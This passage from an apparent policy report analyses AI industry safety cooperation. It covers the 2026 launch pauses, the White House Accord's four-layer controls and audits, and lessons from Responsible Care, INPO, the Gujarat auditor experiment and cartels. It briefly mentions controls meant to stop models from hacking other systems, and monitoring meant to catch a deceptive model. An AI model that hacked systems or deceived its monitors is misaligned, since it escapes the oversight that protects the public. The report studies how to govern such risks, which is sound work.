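There is some evidence that cooperation contributed to these delays, but it is weaker. OpenAI's September halt came after its chief executive had publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace and had matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators. This may have made it easier for OpenAI to stop, since it had less reason to fear that rivals would mock or exploit a delay. But the halt also came only a few days after a new security failure, which explains the timing better. Cooperation explains Meta's delay least well. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delayed launch on 15 September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down,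 according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Rivals' behavior during the pauses is hard to interpret. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident at OpenAI, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Neither company delayed a finished product in response to OpenAI's trouble, but the launches are not evidence that either sped up to take advantage, because both must have trained their models before OpenAI stopped.

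The pauses therefore show that a frontier developer can stop valuable work for weeks after its own systems fail. They are much weaker evidence that developers would stop because of a shared danger that nobody has yet blamed on any one of them.

### The White House Accord

The most recent joint commitment is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump and six technology executives signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

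Each signatory agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards work as intended.
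4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Outside review and board oversight would be a bigger change for some signatories than for others. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework at 90 percent for oversight by a board committee and Anthropic's at 25 percent. The other four signatories' frameworks scored 10 percent or less, and those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also scored only 10 percent for external audits. The accord will fill these gaps if the companies keep to it.

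Developers face no penalty if they do not keep their commitments under the AI Responsibility Accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and its text only raises the possibility of turning its measures into law later. In June, he had ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a move away from government oversight and towards what Trump called "self-policing".

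The terms also leave a great deal to each company's discretion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which could make their audits more comparable. Gan observes that these meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, though the commitments cover safety controls and do not restrict the speed of development.

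The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model of competing labs predicts that it will not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to devote more resources to safety. Gan calculates the reduction by assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when labs race and devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety.

| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
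|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Racing labs speed up when safety spending rises, just as they do when safety research becomes more productive. Spending five times as much on safety therefore leaves the risk far higher than a common rule would, even if labs under that rule spent no more on safety than before.

The last row probably exaggerates this response. In that row, safety and capability research use all the computing power, leaving none to serve customers. This is possible in the model only because it omits revenue from customers, whom a real company could not stop serving for long. Gan's labs also never react to one another, so his model omits another way audits might help, by showing competitors that a developer has kept a norm.

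The accord does little to provide such evidence. It does not require companies to publish what their auditors find, so the reports may go no further than each company's board. The companies also did not agree on a speed limit, so auditors have none to check. The accord thus repeats the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which gave the public no way to learn whether companies had carried them out. The companies could fix much of this by publishing their audits, without changing the accord.

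The six companies that signed the AI accord had taken only the first steps by early December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates for some of the work. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

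A company that hired its auditor on the last permitted day would leave the auditor only a month before that meeting. METR's report on a single incident, the Hugging Face attack, came out 44 days after the period it covered, so some boards may have to review compliance before an auditor has finished any work.

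## Self-policing and cartels in other industries

AI developers have a short record of safety commitments, but chemical makers and nuclear operators have policed their own safety for decades. Economists have also tested, in India, what happens when factories no longer choose their own auditors. Cartels have worse aims, but they show how long competitors can keep an agreement that each could profit from breaking.

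### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned American public opinion against the whole chemical industry. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). This was partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

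King and Lenox studied the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began and then improved more slowly. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 progress sped up only among firms outside the programme.

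This comparison may be misleading because companies chose whether to join. Some might have joined to improve their image because they found their pollution hard to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it was, while others might have joined because they were already cleaning up and the codes cost them little, which would make it look better. King and Lenox therefore also compared firms and plants with themselves before and after a change in membership. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

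Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to reduce pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

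Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. That would cancel about four years of the plants' average annual reduction of 4 percent. The size of the increase is uncertain. Their earlier working paper, which covered fewer plants, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. The method also assumes that what a company learns at a plant in one state does not make it cheaper to reduce pollution at its plants in another. Still, neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average. King and Lenox suggest that membership might even have done harm by making companies look alike to outsiders, which put less pressure on the worst polluters to improve.

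The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, plausibly because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its routine emissions.

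The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory in 2005. It says that accredited auditors examine headquarters and individual plants, and that certification is renewed every three years. The auditors check that a company has a management system for improving its performance, not whether its emissions have fallen.

Third-party certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants in the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large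 one.

Like the chemical companies, AI developers share a reputation, set their own targets in their safety frameworks, and cannot freely punish one another. The audits under the White House Accord could therefore disappoint as certification did if auditors only confirm that each company has the required controls. But AI developers may have a stronger interest in safety than polluters do, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. The accident results are the better guide to dangers that would hurt the developer, while the pollution results are the better guide to harms that fall mostly on other people.

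Researchers would also struggle to repeat these studies for AI. American factories must report their toxic emissions every year whether or not they join a voluntary programme, so economists could compare members with non-members. There is no comparable public measure of the risk each AI developer creates.

### Nuclear operators who grade one another

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and its board consists mostly of their chief executives.

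INPO inspects plants far more thoroughly than Responsible Care inspected chemical companies. The Oil & Gas Journal describes teams of about 20 people, some of them full-time inspectors. According to a government commission quoted in NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog, an inspection takes five to six weeks, including two weeks studying data from the plant beforehand and two weeks on site. If the whole team worked throughout, one inspection would take 23 to 28 person-months, about as much labour as Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI.

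INPO then grades the plants and presents all the grades at a conference of the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers. Outsiders do not see the grades. INPO defends this secrecy in its contribution to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, arguing that plant employees speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to keep the information private.

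A bad evaluation can also cost a company money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, and that INPO's evaluations affect its members' premiums. The strongest sanction comes from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC did its own inspection and then ordered a shutdown.

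Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But nobody can compare members with nonmembers, because all the operators joined. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO cannot take all the credit for the improvement.

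Nuclear operators had less reason than AI developers to keep secrets from one another. Most were regulated utilities that sold electricity in separate areas, so an operator lost almost nothing by telling another how to keep a pump from failing. An AI developer that explained how it had made a training run safer, however, might help a competitor train a better model. Safer operation also saved nuclear operators money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

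INPO is now having trouble attracting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join within the year, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that persuade established operators to put up with INPO's inspections. The NRC's chair has defended a plan for fewer federal inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections could weaken the NRC, whose power helps INPO maintain that culture.

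AI developers could copy the private grading. A few chief executives already know one another, and a grade for safety practices does not limit what anyone sells. However, a developer might welcome a rival's bad grade and leak it to customers. Insurance would be harder to copy. American law requires nuclear operators to carry liability insurance, so they cannot avoid insurers' demands by going without it, and Askell and colleagues doubted that any insurer could cover a large enough AI disaster.

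### The Gujarat audit experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment that tested the effect of an auditor's independence, which the records of INPO and Responsible Care do not isolate. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing clients.

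The two-year experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | No routine checks | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements |
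| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate reports in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors therefore caught at most about one violator in eight. Many of their false readings were just below the legal limit.

The reforms made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on the plants in the reformed group. This suggests that incentives, not lack of skill, caused most of the false reports.

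Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a moderate reduction that came mostly from the heaviest polluters. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity or close it.

Companies were placed in each system at random, so the experiment avoids the self-selection problem that complicates the chemical studies. However, the plants received the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. For example, random assignment of auditors might have achieved less without the repeat measurements.

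For AI, the results support paying auditors from a shared fund and having a government assign them, instead of letting each company choose its own as the White House Accord does. A second team could also repeat some of the auditors' tests, which would work best for standardised tests on a fixed version of a model. Repetition would be less informative about a judgement such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model, because two competent teams could honestly disagree.

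Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had many, but only a few organisations can assess frontier models, and some of them already work for several developers. Honest findings may have less effect if they go only to a company's board rather than to a regulator that can punish the company.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews statistical studies and histories of individual cartels. The average cartel in these studies lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and others lasted a decade or more.

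An agreement among AI developers that lasted five years, as long as a typical cartel, would cover the 48 months that AI development takes under a common rule in Gan's 25 percent case. In his 75 percent case, development takes 69 months, so the agreement would end nine months too soon.

Cheating destroyed some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow conclude that new competitors and changing business conditions were bigger problems. If a new process lowers one member's costs, for example, that member may demand a larger share of the market. Price wars often broke out while members were bargaining over such changes. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, price wars start because members cannot tell cheating from weak demand. Cartels lasted longer if they had an organisation that could adjust the terms without conflict.

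Successful cartels also monitored their members in several ways at once. Members often reported their sales to a trade association or another central office, which could compare the figures. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to compensate by buying from members that had sold less. This made overselling less profitable without a price war, much as transfers between firms replace harsher punishments in Naghizadeh and Liu's model.

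Researchers know most about the illegal cartels that authorities have caught, and these may not be typical. For example, suppose that 100 cartels would last one year if left alone and another 100 would last nine years. Each year the authorities have a 10 percent chance of finding each surviving cartel, and they end every one they find.

| | One-year cartels | Nine-year cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Number that exist | 100 | 100 |
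| Number that authorities find | 10 | 61 |
| Average life of those found | 1 year | 4.3 years |

A researcher who studied only the detected cartels would find that 86 percent were durable, although only half of all 200 were. The researcher would also underestimate how long durable cartels can last, because the authorities ended them early. The detected cartels would have lasted an average of 3.8 years, whereas all 200 would have averaged five years without intervention.

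Evidence from detected cartels could be biased in either direction. Cartels that collapse quickly may leave no trace, and the most disciplined ones may never be caught. Detected cartels also tend to leave good records of meetings and sales reports, so researchers may overestimate how much organisation a cartel needs. Levenstein and Suslow's evidence includes cartels that operated openly when they were legal, which reduces the detection problem. But some of those cartels had help from governments or could use enforceable contracts, which are not available to illegal cartels.

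AI developers would probably have to revise their agreements even more often than cartels do. If computing power doubles twice a year, as Gan assumes, a limit on training that seems strict this year may be irrelevant next year. A regulator could update the limit without the antitrust risk of repeated private talks. New developers could also undermine an agreement, as new competitors undermined many cartels.

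Cartels have an easier task than AI developers in other respects. Counting tonnes of a chemical is easier than measuring hidden research progress. A cartel member that sells too much can compensate the others afterwards, and a cartel that collapses in a price war can sometimes form again. But an AI developer that has gained a decisive lead by breaking a safety norm cannot easily give it back.
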